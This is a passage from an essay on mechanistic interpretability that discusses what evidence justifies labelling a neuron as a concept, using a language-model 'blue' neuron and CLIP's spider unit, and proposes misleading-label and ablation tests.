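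In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude, for example, that a neuron in a language model corresponds to the concept of blue if it is strongly active whenever the word "blue" appears, is nearly silent otherwise, and can push the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. The same evidence fits a neuron that represents only the word "blue", since reading the word also makes talk of blue things more likely. Researchers could learn more by giving the model a passage about a blue door that somebody has since painted red, asking what colour the door is now, and checking whether the neuron still pushes the model towards "blue".

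### What should the spider unit be called?

Images with misleading labels can distinguish between three descriptions of a spider unit. For example, a museum might have put the wrong card next to some of its specimens.

| What the unit signals | A spider, no card | Only the word "spider" | A beetle with a card reading "spider" | A spider with a card reading "beetle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider is visible | Active | Silent | Silent | Active |
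| The word "spider" is visible | Silent | Active | Active | Silent |
| The image has to do with spiders | Active | Active | Active | Active |

Only a unit of the last kind responds to both the picture and the word, as the invariance test requires. A unit that signalled the presence of a spider would fail, because an image of the word contains no spider. Passing the test is therefore evidence against reading the label "spider" as "a spider is present", which people might naturally do.

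The unit may still be related to the concept. Someone who sees a beetle beside a card reading "spider" and thinks "that's not a spider" is using the concept of a spider to reject the label. A unit that takes part in thoughts about spiders should therefore be active then too, so its activity on a conflict image can't show whether the network treats the label as correct or incorrect.

Suppressing the unit could help, if researchers also ask the network questions that depend on different cues. For the beetle with the card "spider", they could ask how many legs this animal has (six) and how many the animal named on the card has (eight). For a spider with the card "beetle", the answers are eight and six. A network that gets all four right is using the picture or the word as each question requires. If suppressing the unit then disrupts the two answers about spiders but not the two about beetles,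 the network is using the unit to reason about spiders, whether the cue is a picture or a word.

This experiment needs both parts because the answer alone doesn't show how the network reached it or whether the spider unit contributed. A network that can't read and one that compares the card with the animal might both call the beetle a beetle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that also matches its internal steps.

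Nobody has reported a test like this for CLIP's spider neuron, and the test wouldn't work on CLIP because CLIP doesn't answer questions. On the evidence so far, "active on images to do with spiders or Spider-Man" would be an accurate label. Calling the neuron "the spider concept" would also imply that the network uses it to represent spiders in particular, and that no other unit does so. Barez and colleagues give a reason for caution about the second claim. Researchers found a direction that controls whether a language model refuses a request, but the model may also represent refusal in ways they haven't found.

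The evidence a label needs depends on how it will be used. Finding pictures of spiders in a large collection requires a unit that is sensitive and specific, whether or not the network uses that unit. Stopping a model from talking about spiders requires a unit with the right causal effects. Using a unit as an alarm, for example to warn that a model is being dishonest, requires knowing how often the unit fails to fire when it should. Some features whose descriptions scored over 0.9 did not respond to any new examples.
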